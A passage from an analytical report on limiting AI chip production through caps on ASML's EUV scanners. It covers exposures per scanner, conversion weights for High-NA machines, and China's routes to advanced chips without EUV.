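Wafer counts suggest that scanners do not make as many as 1.4 million exposures a year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates world output of 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers from TSMC's revenue, its wafer prices and its market share. The quarterly figures for 2025 add up to about 1.4 million wafers of the 3-nanometre generation and 2.4 million of the 5-nanometre generation. At 20 and 10 exposures per wafer respectively, these required about 52 million exposures. Around 250 scanners were in service in the middle of that year. At Patel's rate they could have made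 148 million exposures, leaving 96 million for memory, other generations of processors and development work. At 1.4 million each they could have made 350 million, leaving almost 300 million for those uses. The exposure counts per wafer are rough and some scanners were still being set up, but the comparison makes the higher rate hard to believe and fits Patel's rate or a lower one.

The throughput fabs achieve can rise a lot, however. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reported 2.5 million wafers processed with EUV in 2019. Chipmakers had 38 machines of the main production model by the middle of that year, which works out to about 66,000 wafers per machine. That is a ninth of Patel's figure, although the count may leave out repeat exposures of the same wafer. Fabs were also still learning to use the machines then. Three to five scanners per gigawatt is a defensible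 range for Rubin chips today, but the number will probably fall as throughput improves.

### The 200-gigawatt ceiling

If printing the chips for one gigawatt of data centres takes 3.5 scanners working for a year, the 700 scanners that Patel expects by 2030 could print enough for 200 gigawatts of new data centres every year. There may be more than 700 by then, since Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* considers it very likely that ASML will expand further in 2028.

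At 200 gigawatts a year, the scanners could supply in one year all the computing the world is estimated to need by 2030, counting everything in service (Bain, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to add a gigawatt a week, which would occupy about 180 of the 700 scanners, or 26 percent.

The ceiling assumes that AI gets every exposure and phones, laptops and ordinary servers get none. Patel acknowledges that this will not happen. If AI gets half, the ceiling falls to 100 gigawatts. The table shows how the result changes with AI's share and the number of exposures per scanner. The last three columns give the gigawatts that 700 scanners could supply each year.

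| Basis for throughput | Exposures per scanner per year | Scanners per gigawatt | 100% to AI | 60% to AI | 25% to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, low end | 300,000 | 6.7 | 105 | 63 | 26 |
| Chen, high end | 400,000 | 5.0 | 140 | 84 | 35 |
| ASML's 2018 rule | 540,000 | 3.7 | 189 | 113 | 47 |
| Patel, 75 an hour | 590,000 | 3.4 | 207 | 124 | 52 |
| 150 an hour | 1,180,000 | 1.7 | 414 | 248 | 103 |
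| Live in the Future | 1,400,000 | 1.4 | 490 | 294 | 123 |
| 230 an hour | 1,810,000 | 1.1 | 635 | 381 | 159 |

Estimates of AI's share of advanced wafers differ widely because they measure different things. Epoch AI finds that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12 percent of the world's 3-to-5-nanometre wafers in 2025. On its methodology page, Epoch gives about 10 percent, using TSMC's capacity as the base, and says that Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. They count only that generation, which the main AI chips are moving to in 2026, and include the processors and network chips that go into AI servers.

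Neither figure gives AI's share of all EUV exposures, since both leave out memory, but Patel's numbers allow a rough estimate. He expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, that would occupy 70 scanners, or about a quarter of the 275 in service at the start of the year. This assumes every chip is a Rubin. Most of Nvidia's 2026 output is still the previous generation, Blackwell, which uses an older process with fewer EUV layers, so the true share for those 20 gigawatts is probably smaller. Data centres in other countries add to AI's total share.

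A treaty that capped the number of scanners would therefore still allow AI chip production to grow a lot. If AI uses about a quarter of the exposures, chipmakers could quadruple their output of AI chips without new scanners by making nothing else. They have already started to shift capacity. Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving a quarter of the smartphone wafers to AI in 2026 would yield the 700,000 extra Rubin processors mentioned above, or about two gigawatts' worth. Limited supplies of memory and packaging could keep actual output well below what the scanners allow, as they did in 2025. But a government that wanted more AI chips quickly would probably divert capacity from phones and laptops before seeking more scanners.

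### More computing power from the same scanners

Patel's calculation leaves out improvements in throughput, as he says himself. These have been substantial, even for machines already in fabs. ASML delivered the first NXE:3800E with a speed of 195 wafers an hour and promised a later upgrade to 220, a 13 percent increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*. ASML's finance chief wrote in *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* that sales of service and such upgrades rose in 2025, mainly because more machines were in use.

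Live in the Future calculates that raising an installed base of 280 scanners from 200 to 230 wafers an hour would add as much capacity as about 40 new machines. Many older scanners start well below 200, so that figure is too optimistic as an average. Forty machines would still be nearly two thirds of ASML's planned Low-NA shipments for 2026. Fabs also have a strong incentive to buy upgrades. The 3.5 scanners needed to make the chips for a gigawatt of AI computing capacity cost about 1.2 billion dollars, by Patel's estimate, while the gigawatt itself costs about 50 billion.

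If ASML's next scanner, the NXE:3800F, exposes 260 wafers an hour, up from 230 for the current model, the 85 machines the company plans for 2027 would do the work of 96 current ones. ASML has also demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, compared with about 500 watts today. Live in the Future expects it to raise throughput to 330 wafers an hour by about 2030. Klaus Hummler, ASML's technical lead for the NXE:3800E's light source, attributes earlier gains in power to better tin droplets, a stronger laser, an improved collector mirror and tighter control of the plasma.

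Doubling the light raises the rated speed by only half, from 220 to 330 wafers an hour, because the stages still need time to move. The gain should be larger in fabs that use high doses. A wafer takes 16.4 seconds at 220 an hour and 10.9 at 330. If the stronger light explains the whole difference, about 11 of the 16.4 seconds are spent under the light. At twice the dose, the stronger source would then raise speed by two thirds, from about 130 wafers an hour to 220. So the rated figures may understate how much a stronger source adds in practice.

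Fabs can also get more from each wafer. Epoch AI calculates the number of wafers needed for a batch of AI chips as follows:

wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of good dies × share that survive packaging)

A die is one piece of silicon cut from the wafer. Epoch AI estimates that 50 to 85 percent of dies made with the most advanced processes work, with larger dies at the lower end. A fab that improved from 50 to 85 percent would get 70 percent more working chips from the same exposures. A fab can also use fewer exposures per wafer. TSMC cut the number of EUV layers in its 3-nanometre process from about 25 to 19, which allows the same scanners to print almost a third more wafers.

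Better designs have had the largest effect. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against about 5,000 trillion for Rubin. Part of that gain comes from finer processes and from using more silicon in each module, and Patel warns that the chips were designed with different priorities, the recent ones for less precise arithmetic. But he also compares Hopper and Blackwell, two generations that TSMC makes with the same process family. When they run certain large language models at 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second, Blackwell is about 20 times as fast. He attributes most of this to faster connections between chips, which a limit on scanners would not restrict.

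### What a rule should count

Counting machines is easiest, and a government could check the count against ASML's deliveries. But a count treats an NXE:3400C, which exposes 136 wafers an hour at a dose of 30 mJ/cm², as equal to an NXE:3800E, which exposes 220. Suppose a fab has ten of each, plus ten NXE:3600Ds. Together they can expose 5,160 wafers an hour at that dose. If the owner replaced the NXE:3400Cs with NXE:3800Es, the fab would still have 30 scanners, but their combined speed would rise 16 percent, to 6,000 wafers an hour. A limit on the number of machines would give every owner a reason to do this, and ASML a reason to make each machine faster.

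Wafers are closer to what the rule is meant to limit. Wafer counts would also include chips made without EUV, and could separate AI chips from phone chips if fabs reported what they print. Outsiders can estimate them to some extent. Epoch AI's counts of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers for 2025 are 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. But wafers need different amounts of scanner work. A memory wafer takes four or five exposures and a 3-nanometre processor wafer about 20, so negotiators would need a separate weight for each process and would have to revise the weights whenever chipmakers changed the number of layers. TSMC also shifts some layers to other fabs when it is short of capacity, so two fabs could report the same wafer.

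Exposures avoid both problems, because each one happens on a particular machine and takes a known amount of its time. A rule could limit the number of exposures that fabs make, but inspectors would then need the scanners' operating records. It could more easily limit capacity, which is the number of wafers that all the scanners could expose in a year at a fixed dose. The fab in the example would declare 5,160 wafers an hour, or about 45 million exposures a year. Upgrading a scanner from 195 to 220 wafers an hour would raise the declared figure as soon as ASML installed the upgrade. The rule would have to specify the dose, because otherwise the NXE:3400C, rated at 170 wafers an hour at 20 mJ/cm², would appear faster than the NXE:3600D, rated at 160 wafers an hour at 30 mJ/cm².

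Measuring capacity at a fixed dose also has weaknesses. Fabs would get fewer exposures than they declared, so a limit at the current level would leave them room to grow by using better resists or reducing downtime. They could also move some layers to DUV machines and get more computing power from each exposure through higher yields and better chip designs. High-NA scanners would need their own conversion factor. Malik reports in *The Future Of EUV* that Intel found one High-NA exposure can replace three Low-NA ones.

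For Low-NA scanners, a limit on exposure capacity is the best of these options, with a register of machines to establish the total. Wafer reports would also be useful as evidence of AI's share, the number that can change most without any change in the scanners.

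## Deciding how a High-NA scanner should count

A High-NA scanner may be worth less than one Low-NA scanner on one layer of a chip and more than two on another, so the right conversion factor depends on what the fab prints.

### What the larger aperture changes

High-NA scanners use the same light as Low-NA ones but have an aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. *High NA EUV lithography*, from the Belgian research institute imec, puts the increase at 67 percent. By the Rayleigh formula, the smallest printable feature is inversely proportional to the aperture, and in practice it shrinks from 13 nanometres to 8. Tom's Hardware estimates that a single exposure can print about 2.9 times as many transistors in the same area, because lines can be thinner and closer together in both directions.

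A wider cone of light needs larger mirrors. EUV light also reflects off the mask at a slight angle, so if the cone is too wide, the incoming and outgoing light overlap. ASML uses anamorphic optics, which shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction and the usual fourfold in the other. This keeps the cone at the mask narrow enough to prevent the overlap, but a standard 6-inch mask then covers only half the usual area on the wafer, about 430 square millimetres instead of 858.

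The smaller rectangle is a particular problem for AI chips. According to TNW's *TSMC backs ASML's plan for bigger masks*, processors designed by Nvidia and Google already measure about 800 square millimetres. A High-NA scanner has to print a chip of that size in two halves and join them, which engineers call stitching. This takes extra time, and defects tend to appear at the seam. Designers can also arrange the chip so that its parts fit within the smaller field, as Intel recommends in a joint announcement with ASML (2026).

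A High-NA scanner lets a fab print some layers with fewer exposures. Tom's Hardware's *ASML explores Hyper-NA chipmaking tools as the next step in shrinking transistors* gives the finest spacing that Low-NA can print in one exposure as about 26 nanometres from one line to the next. The 3-nanometre generation needs 21 to 24 nanometres, so TSMC designed one version of that process to use two exposures for the finest patterns. High-NA can print a spacing of about 16 nanometres in one exposure, and Intel has used it to replace three exposures with one on some layers.

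A High-NA scanner costs about $400 million, roughly twice as much as a Low-NA one, according to Reuters' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. Intel says an EXE:5200B, the current model, weighs 150 tonnes, travels in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble. Owners of existing fabs may also have to alter their buildings to fit the machines.

### How far chipmakers have got

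ASML shipped the first EXE:5200B, a High-NA scanner, in April 2025. Its *Strategic report* gives the machine's speed as 175 wafers an hour, 60 percent more than its predecessor, the EXE:5000. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that by September 2026 ten High-NA systems were running at four customers and three more were in transit or being installed. The systems were available for work 84 percent of the time in July. ASML is aiming for 90 percent by the end of the year and 93 percent eventually.

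By mid-July these High-NA scanners had made more than 1.35 million exposures. On Patel's figures, two or three Low-NA scanners in a busy fab make that many in a year. So there is little evidence yet of how fast High-NA scanners work in daily production, and most of the published figures come from ASML and Intel, which both want the machine to succeed.

Intel is the only company selling processors made with High-NA scanners. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July that Intel was using High-NA on selected layers of its 18A process for some of its laptop processors, with the same yields as on Low-NA. Intel qualified those layers on both kinds of machine, so it can use either. Intel has since reported processing more than a million wafers with High-NA, but this total includes tests and research. Its next process, 14A,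 should rely more on High-NA. The market research firm TrendForce expects trial production of 14A in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

Memory makers come next. Samsung plans to use High-NA in volume production of DRAM by 2028, according to its announcement with ASML (2026). SK Hynix is aiming for the same year. Micron has ordered machines but set no date. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told Reuters that memory firms find the change to High-NA easier because their chips are smaller.

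TSMC took the longest to commit to High-NA. In May, Techzine's *ASML expects first High-NA EUV-based chips within a few months* (2026) reported that TSMC preferred to get more out of its existing EUV scanners. LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* reported that TSMC still considered High-NA too expensive in July. Two months later, TSMC and ASML (2026) announced that TSMC would use the machines in volume production from 2030. Negotiators who set a conversion factor that summer would have assumed that the biggest buyer of EUV scanners had no plans to use High-NA.

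TSMC and ASML are also trying to move the industry to 12-inch masks, which would restore the full field. They want a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026) quotes ASML's technology chief, Marco Pieters, as saying that the machines would be 40 percent more productive if the change succeeds.

### Whether the machine pays for itself

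A High-NA scanner costs $400 million and processes 175 wafers an hour, or about $2.3 million for each wafer of hourly capacity. A Low-NA scanner costs $200 million and processes 230 wafers an hour, or about $0.87 million. By this rough measure, one High-NA exposure costs 2.6 times as much in machine time, so it saves money on scanners alone only if it replaces at least three Low-NA exposures.

Fewer exposures also mean fewer masks, processing steps and defects. *Affordable EUV Lithography Supporting Logic and DRAM Roadmaps into the Next Decade* (Storms, 2025) estimates the total saving at 20 to 35 percent of the cost of patterning critical layers. Storms runs High-NA product management at ASML, which sells the scanners. SemiAnalysis has estimated that printing the same layers with two Low-NA exposures may still be cheaper.

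Chen raises a technical doubt in *High-NA Hard Sell*, arguing that High-NA cannot keep its image sharp through a reasonable thickness of resist. The depth over which the image stays in focus falls with the square of the aperture, so it is about a third as deep at 0.55 as at 0.33. Fabs then have to use thinner resist, which absorbs less light and makes random defects more likely. Intel's production on 18A shows that the problem is manageable on some layers, but does not show that it will be manageable on the finest ones, where High-NA is supposed to justify its price.

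Recent commitments from TSMC and the memory makers suggest that they expect High-NA scanners to be worth their cost on at least some layers. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, thinks that adoption now depends mainly on whether chipmakers can justify the cost. If they can justify it only on layers that need two or three Low-NA exposures, they will use High-NA mostly on those layers. In that case, treaty drafters should expect the average High-NA scanner to replace more than one Low-NA scanner.

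### Working out a weight

A weight expresses a High-NA scanner in units of Low-NA scanners:

weight = (High-NA wafers per hour ÷ Low-NA wafers per hour) × Low-NA exposures replaced

At rated speeds of 175 wafers an hour for High-NA and 230 for Low-NA, a High-NA scanner counts as 0.76 Low-NA scanners where it replaces one exposure, 1.52 where it replaces two and 2.28 where it replaces three. Stitching lowers these values because it reduces the High-NA scanner's rated speed to 135 wafers an hour. Van Gerven reports the same speed from acceptance tests but does not say whether they involved stitching.

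The rated speeds also assume different doses. ASML rates the EXE:5200B at 50 millijoules per square centimetre and the Low-NA NXE:3800E at 30. ASML's plans for stronger light sources suggest that a Low-NA scanner spends about two thirds of its time exposing. If so, a dose of 50 would lengthen its time per wafer by about 44 percent and cut its speed from 230 wafers an hour to about 159, which makes High-NA look much better by comparison.

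| Low-NA exposures replaced | Rated speeds (175 and 230) | With stitching (135 and 230) | Both at a dose of 50 (175 and about 159) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.17 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.76 | 3.30 |

Comparing the scanners at an equal dose may also be wrong. Intel expects High-NA to need less light for the same features because its images have better contrast, which would raise the weight further. But if Chen is right about thin resist, fabs may need more light, which would lower the weight.

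The choice of weight makes little difference today. Thirteen High-NA scanners count as about 10 Low-NA machines at the lowest rated weight and 30 at the highest, and that difference is smaller than the uncertainty in Patel's estimate of the installed base. But ASML said in early 2024 that it planned to deliver 20 High-NA scanners a year by 2028. If it does, and keeps to that rate, about 80 will be in service by the end of 2030. They would count as 61 Low-NA machines at the lowest weight and 183 at the highest, a difference of 122, which is more than ASML's planned Low-NA output for 2028.

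### Three ways to write the rule

The simplest rule counts every EUV scanner as one unit. Nobody can dispute the arithmetic, and inspectors don't need to know what the machines print. But suppose a chipmaker with a ceiling of 100 units and 100 Low-NA scanners replaces ten of them with High-NA machines. If it uses those on layers that need three Low-NA exposures, it gets the equivalent of 113 Low-NA scanners without changing its count. It could then sell the ten old machines to a company that is still below its ceiling. Without a treaty the chipmaker might find High-NA too expensive, but at its ceiling it can't add Low-NA scanners, so the rule would speed up the move to High-NA.

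Negotiators could instead write a fixed weight into the treaty, such as 1.5. A chipmaker that used High-NA only where it replaces three exposures would then get 52 percent more capacity than the treaty counted. A memory maker that used it to replace single exposures would get only half the capacity counted. Companies would therefore lobby over the weight before the treaty was signed. Early adopters of High-NA, such as Intel and Samsung, would want a low weight, while companies that rely on Low-NA would want their competitors' machines to count for more.

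A fixed weight also becomes outdated as both kinds of scanner improve. The table uses the planned speeds from Tom's Hardware's account of ASML's roadmap to compare High-NA with the Low-NA model of the same period and with today's 230-wafer-per-hour model. Both comparisons are for layers where High-NA replaces one Low-NA exposure.

| Period | High-NA, wafers an hour | Low-NA, wafers an hour | Weight against the Low-NA model of the period | Weight against today's model |
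|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 175 | 230 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2027–28 | 190 | 260 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 2029–31 | 195 | 300 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 2032–33 | 210 | 330 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

By the early 2030s, a High-NA scanner's weight falls by a sixth if the treaty compares it with the newest Low-NA scanner, and rises by a fifth if the treaty keeps today's scanner as the reference. A treaty that refers only to "a Low-NA scanner" would let each government choose the reference that suits it. Larger masks could change the weight by more than either choice would. The roadmap may also be wrong. A slide from ASML's 2023 roadmap, published by EUV Litho, listed both the EXE:5200B and the NXE:3800E at 220 wafers an hour, which would have given a weight of 1. ASML may have assumed a lower dose for High-NA then, but a weight taken from that slide would now be about 30 percent too high.

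A technical body could revise the weight every year or two, using measured speeds and data on which layers the machines print. Suppose it found that 40 percent of High-NA exposures replaced one Low-NA exposure, 40 percent replaced two and 20 percent replaced three. Each High-NA exposure would then replace 1.8 Low-NA exposures on average, and at rated speeds the weight would be 1.37.

The body would have trouble measuring how many Low-NA exposures a High-NA exposure replaces. Once a chipmaker designs a layer for High-NA, it has no reason to develop the Low-NA version, so nobody can observe how many exposures that version would have taken. Intel's 18A layers are an exception because they run on both machines. Intel also planned a Low-NA option for 14A (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML teases detail of hyper-NA EUV optics*). For other processes, the body could measure the line spacing on finished wafers.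 A layer with lines at least 26 nanometres apart would count as one Low-NA exposure, and a finer layer as two or more. That boundary may shift, because TSMC and others use software to correct the mask pattern and get finer results from Low-NA optics.

Revising the weight would also change how much capacity each country may have. A government whose companies own many High-NA scanners would resist an increase, and could keep an outdated weight in force if the body needed unanimity. Companies could also rush to install machines before an expected increase and then demand that the old weight apply to those machines. The treaty could reduce these risks by setting the formula and leaving the body to supply only the speeds and exposure counts. It could also apply each new weight to all machines from the same date.

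If the weight is too low, chipmakers can use High-NA scanners to produce more computing power than the limit is meant to allow. If it is too high, they will buy Low-NA scanners instead, which the treaty counts more accurately, although firms that planned around High-NA will lose money. This favours starting near the top of the range, at about 2.3, and letting owners claim a lower weight by showing what their machines print. Memory makers with simple layers would then have a reason to hand over data that the technical body could not easily get otherwise. The body would still have to check samples of owners' wafers, because some would misreport their figures.

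### What comes after High-NA

ASML is already planning for a higher aperture, which it calls Hyper-NA. Tom's Hardware reports a main target of 0.75, with 0.85 also under study, and cites an estimate of about $720 million per machine. According to Malik, Jos Benschop of ASML told a conference in 2026 that the company would probably need to move to Hyper-NA by the second half of the 2030s. A ten-year treaty signed in 2028 would still be in force then.

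ASML may never build a scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.75. ASML's Christophe Fouquet told investors in 2024 that the company would build it if customers needed it and the business case made sense. Some of the light would arrive at such steep angles that it would weaken the image, so the optics would have to filter it out and lose brightness. The resist would have to be even thinner. Electrons released in the resist also blur the pattern by about 2 nanometres, which may limit the resolution however good the optics are.

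Before Hyper-NA, ASML intends to move its scanners onto a common platform, and its annual report sets a goal of doing so early in the next decade. The NXE:3800E already shares its lower half, including the wafer stages, with the High-NA series. Storms says the common platform would support apertures of 0.33 and 0.55 and could also take Hyper-NA. In *ASML eyes common EUV platform and massive throughput increases*, van Gerven (2024) reports a target of 400 to 500 wafers an hour, about twice the speed of today's Low-NA machines.

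These plans would break several definitions that look adequate today. A treaty that listed ASML's NXE and EXE series by name might not cover a machine sold under a new name. A treaty that set weights only for apertures of 0.33 and 0.55 would have none for 0.75, so the owner of a 0.75 machine could argue that it was exempt. Putting every aperture from 0.55 upwards in one class would undercount Hyper-NA machines. The amount of detail a scanner can print in one exposure rises with the square of its aperture, so a machine at 0.75 could print about 5.2 times as much as one at 0.33. Even at the EXE:5200B's 175 wafers an hour, it could match up to about four of today's Low-NA scanners.

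A more durable definition would cover any machine that prints chip patterns with light at wavelengths of 13.5 nanometres or less, whatever its name or aperture. The treaty could include a formula that gives each new model a provisional weight based on its aperture and its speed at a fixed dose. The technical body could replace that weight after a year of production data. The provisional weight would have to apply from the day of delivery, or a company could run a new machine uncounted while the body studied it.

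## Estimating how long others need to make AI chips without ASML's EUV scanners

A limit on EUV scanners works only while nobody can make AI chips in quantity without them. Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is how long a state would need to gain that ability. Nearly all the evidence concerns China, which cannot buy EUV scanners and has spent years looking for alternatives.

Estimates differ partly because people mean different things by "in quantity". Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, already makes hundreds of thousands of AI chips, but a treaty could still work despite that. It would be harder to sustain if a rival could match a noticeable share of the capacity it limits. A useful small threshold is a year's output with as much computing power as one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin processors, and a useful large one is ten gigawatts. At Patel's figure of 3.5 scanners per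 gigawatt, making ten gigawatts of chips in a year takes 35 EUV scanners, about a tenth of the 340 that should be in service at the end of 2026.

### How SMIC prints fine lines without EUV

In one exposure, a DUV immersion scanner can print lines no closer together than about 76 nanometres, centre to centre. To go finer, a fab prints temporary lines, coats them with a thin film and etches away everything except the film on their sides. Each line leaves two thin walls behind, so the spacing halves. The fab can use those walls as the temporary lines for a second round, which halves the spacing again. Engineers call one round double patterning and two rounds quadruple patterning. The halving needs no extra exposure, but the walls run in unbroken stripes, so the fab has to expose the wafer again to cut them to length. Every added exposure has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres,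 or the chip fails.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses both versions. SemiAnalysis took apart the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC makes for Huawei on its newest process, N+3 (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). The ridges of silicon that form its transistors are about 32 nanometres apart, which is consistent with printing lines 128 nanometres apart and halving the spacing twice. Its finest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, compared with 36 nanometres on Intel's latest laptop processors, but Ahmad and Wagner call that comparison cherry-picked because it covers only one layer of wiring.

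Transistor density is a fairer measure. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that uses some EUV. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* puts N+3 well short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. TSMC's process for Rubin reaches about 224 million, according to Epoch AI. The Huawei phone chip performs like those in three-year-old Android flagships, and it wastes power. A low-power core in an Apple chip does 20 percent more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5.

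SMIC still has room to improve. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a successor, N+4, with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, and an N+5 with about 164 million, which would match the density of one version of Intel's 18A. Each change looks feasible individually, but together they add masks and leave less margin for error. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, reports that experts doubt further steps would be economically viable, because dies get bigger, yields fall and manufacturing takes longer. Economic viability matters less to a government that wants the chips for strategic reasons. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's throughout the next five years.

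Huawei also plans to stack layers of transistors, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first AI chip to use it is due in 2030. Stacking shortens the wires and packs more transistors into each package, but it does little to ease a shortage of lithography, since the fab still has to print every layer.

### Yields, volumes and costs

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. Each Ascend is also less powerful, so Huawei's 2026 output equals about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a processor from 2022, while Nvidia's equals about 23 million. Measured this way, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the upper end of Epoch AI's confidence range.

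The 2025 figure is poor evidence of what SMIC can produce. The Decoder reports that Huawei had got around export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million chips at two dies each. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months, so 2026 is the first year in which Huawei has had to rely mainly on dies made in China.

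Those dies often fail. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20 percent. Tom's Hardware reports the same yield for Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, which competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. If the premium applies per wafer and yields are 20 percent at SMIC and 60 percent at TSMC, a working SMIC die costs more than four times as much as a working TSMC one (1.45 × 60 / 20 = 4.35), mostly because of the lower yield.

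Even so, SMIC seems able to print enough. The newest Ascend, the 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each:

- A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 143 such dies.
- At a yield of 20 percent, about 29 of them work, enough for 14 chips.
- Making 1.5 million chips would then take about 105,000 wafers a year, or 9,000 a month.

SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to make 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 by 2027, according to The Decoder. Huawei would need about a fifth of the 45,000. The American Enterprise Institute gives a lower 2026 target of 1.6 million dies, enough for only 800,000 two-die chips, which would need even fewer wafers.

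China also has enough immersion DUV scanners. ASML shipped 129 of them in 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese buyers took about 90. It also estimates that one machine can make at most 2.4 million exposures a year. If fabs achieve half of that, and each wafer needs the 34 DUV steps that ASML once gave for a 7-nanometre chip, Huawei's 105,000 wafers would occupy three scanners. N+3 certainly needs more steps, but even twice as many would require only six machines out of a fleet of several hundred.

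Huawei is short of memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM dies, and the leading suppliers are not Chinese. In 2026 Huawei is relying on leftover Samsung memory, smuggled memory and slower Chinese-made memory. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times as much as Chinese firms will produce that year, its output would reach about 11 percent.

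Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand for its AI chips even in China. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the better version of the 950 in a single data centre. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only twice that many of this version in 2026.

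The whole DUV route currently replaces only one or two of about 340 EUV scanners. A Rubin processor performs about 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, and an H100 about 2 quadrillion. The 100,000 Rubins that one EUV scanner can support in a year therefore equal about 875,000 H100s, almost exactly Huawei's estimated output for 2026. On Patel's lower figure for Rubin, which is for 16-bit operations, Huawei's output matches what nearly two scanners can support.

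### How far the DUV route depends on ASML

The DUV route also relies on ASML, which made most of the immersion scanners in Chinese fabs. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites an expert who says ASML needs to maintain the machines about every six months. CNAS concludes that without this service, China's fleet would degrade significantly within a year. That estimate may be too short, because CNAS favours tighter controls and Chinese engineers, who have reportedly already modified some of the machines to make advanced chips, might keep them running longer. But if CNAS is even roughly right, a treaty that covered service on immersion scanners as well as EUV sales could lengthen the breakout time considerably.

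China is starting to make its own immersion DUV scanners, and *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that they were moving towards limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts production at five a year, compared with ASML's 130. At that rate, China would need 18 years to replace the machines it bought in 2024. SMIC's know-how is spreading faster than Chinese scanners are. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license its two newest processes to another chipmaker, Hua Hong, so a measure aimed at SMIC alone would now miss part of the production.

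### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025, *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* (Potkin, Reuters) reported that China had secretly built a prototype EUV machine, citing two people with knowledge of the project and others for particular details. A team that included former ASML engineers finished the prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor because the team enlarged it to get more power after early attempts to match the size of ASML's machines failed. At the time of the report, it generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In August 2026, James wrote that the prototype was still not making chips.

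The optics are the main problem. China cannot buy mirrors from Zeiss, and according to Potkin's sources this is largely why the prototype lags behind ASML's machines. An institute in Changchun got the prototype running by integrating EUV light into its own optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work. Even Zeiss needs months to make each mirror, so a laboratory that made one adequate set by hand would be far from making fifty sets a year.

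The team has also salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hide the buyer's identity. The prototype also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. This is a reasonable way to learn how a scanner works, but every scavenged component would need a Chinese manufacturer before China could build the machines in quantity.

In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source with a claimed output of 15 watts and 90 percent Chinese components (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production three to five years away and names power and long-term stability as the main difficulties.

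The 15 watts probably overstates how much light a scanner would receive. ASML measures power where the light enters the scanner's optics, after a mirror has collected it. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, which summarises Tom's Hardware's reporting, says Langdao's figure seems to be the power at the plasma. That would fit the company's other figures, a 1,000-watt laser and a conversion efficiency above 2 percent, which would give about 20 watts at the plasma. Even if all 15 watts reached the optics, a scanner that exposes 125 wafers an hour at 250 watts would expose only about 11 an hour. Langdao did not switch the source on at the trade fair, and nobody outside the company has confirmed its figures.

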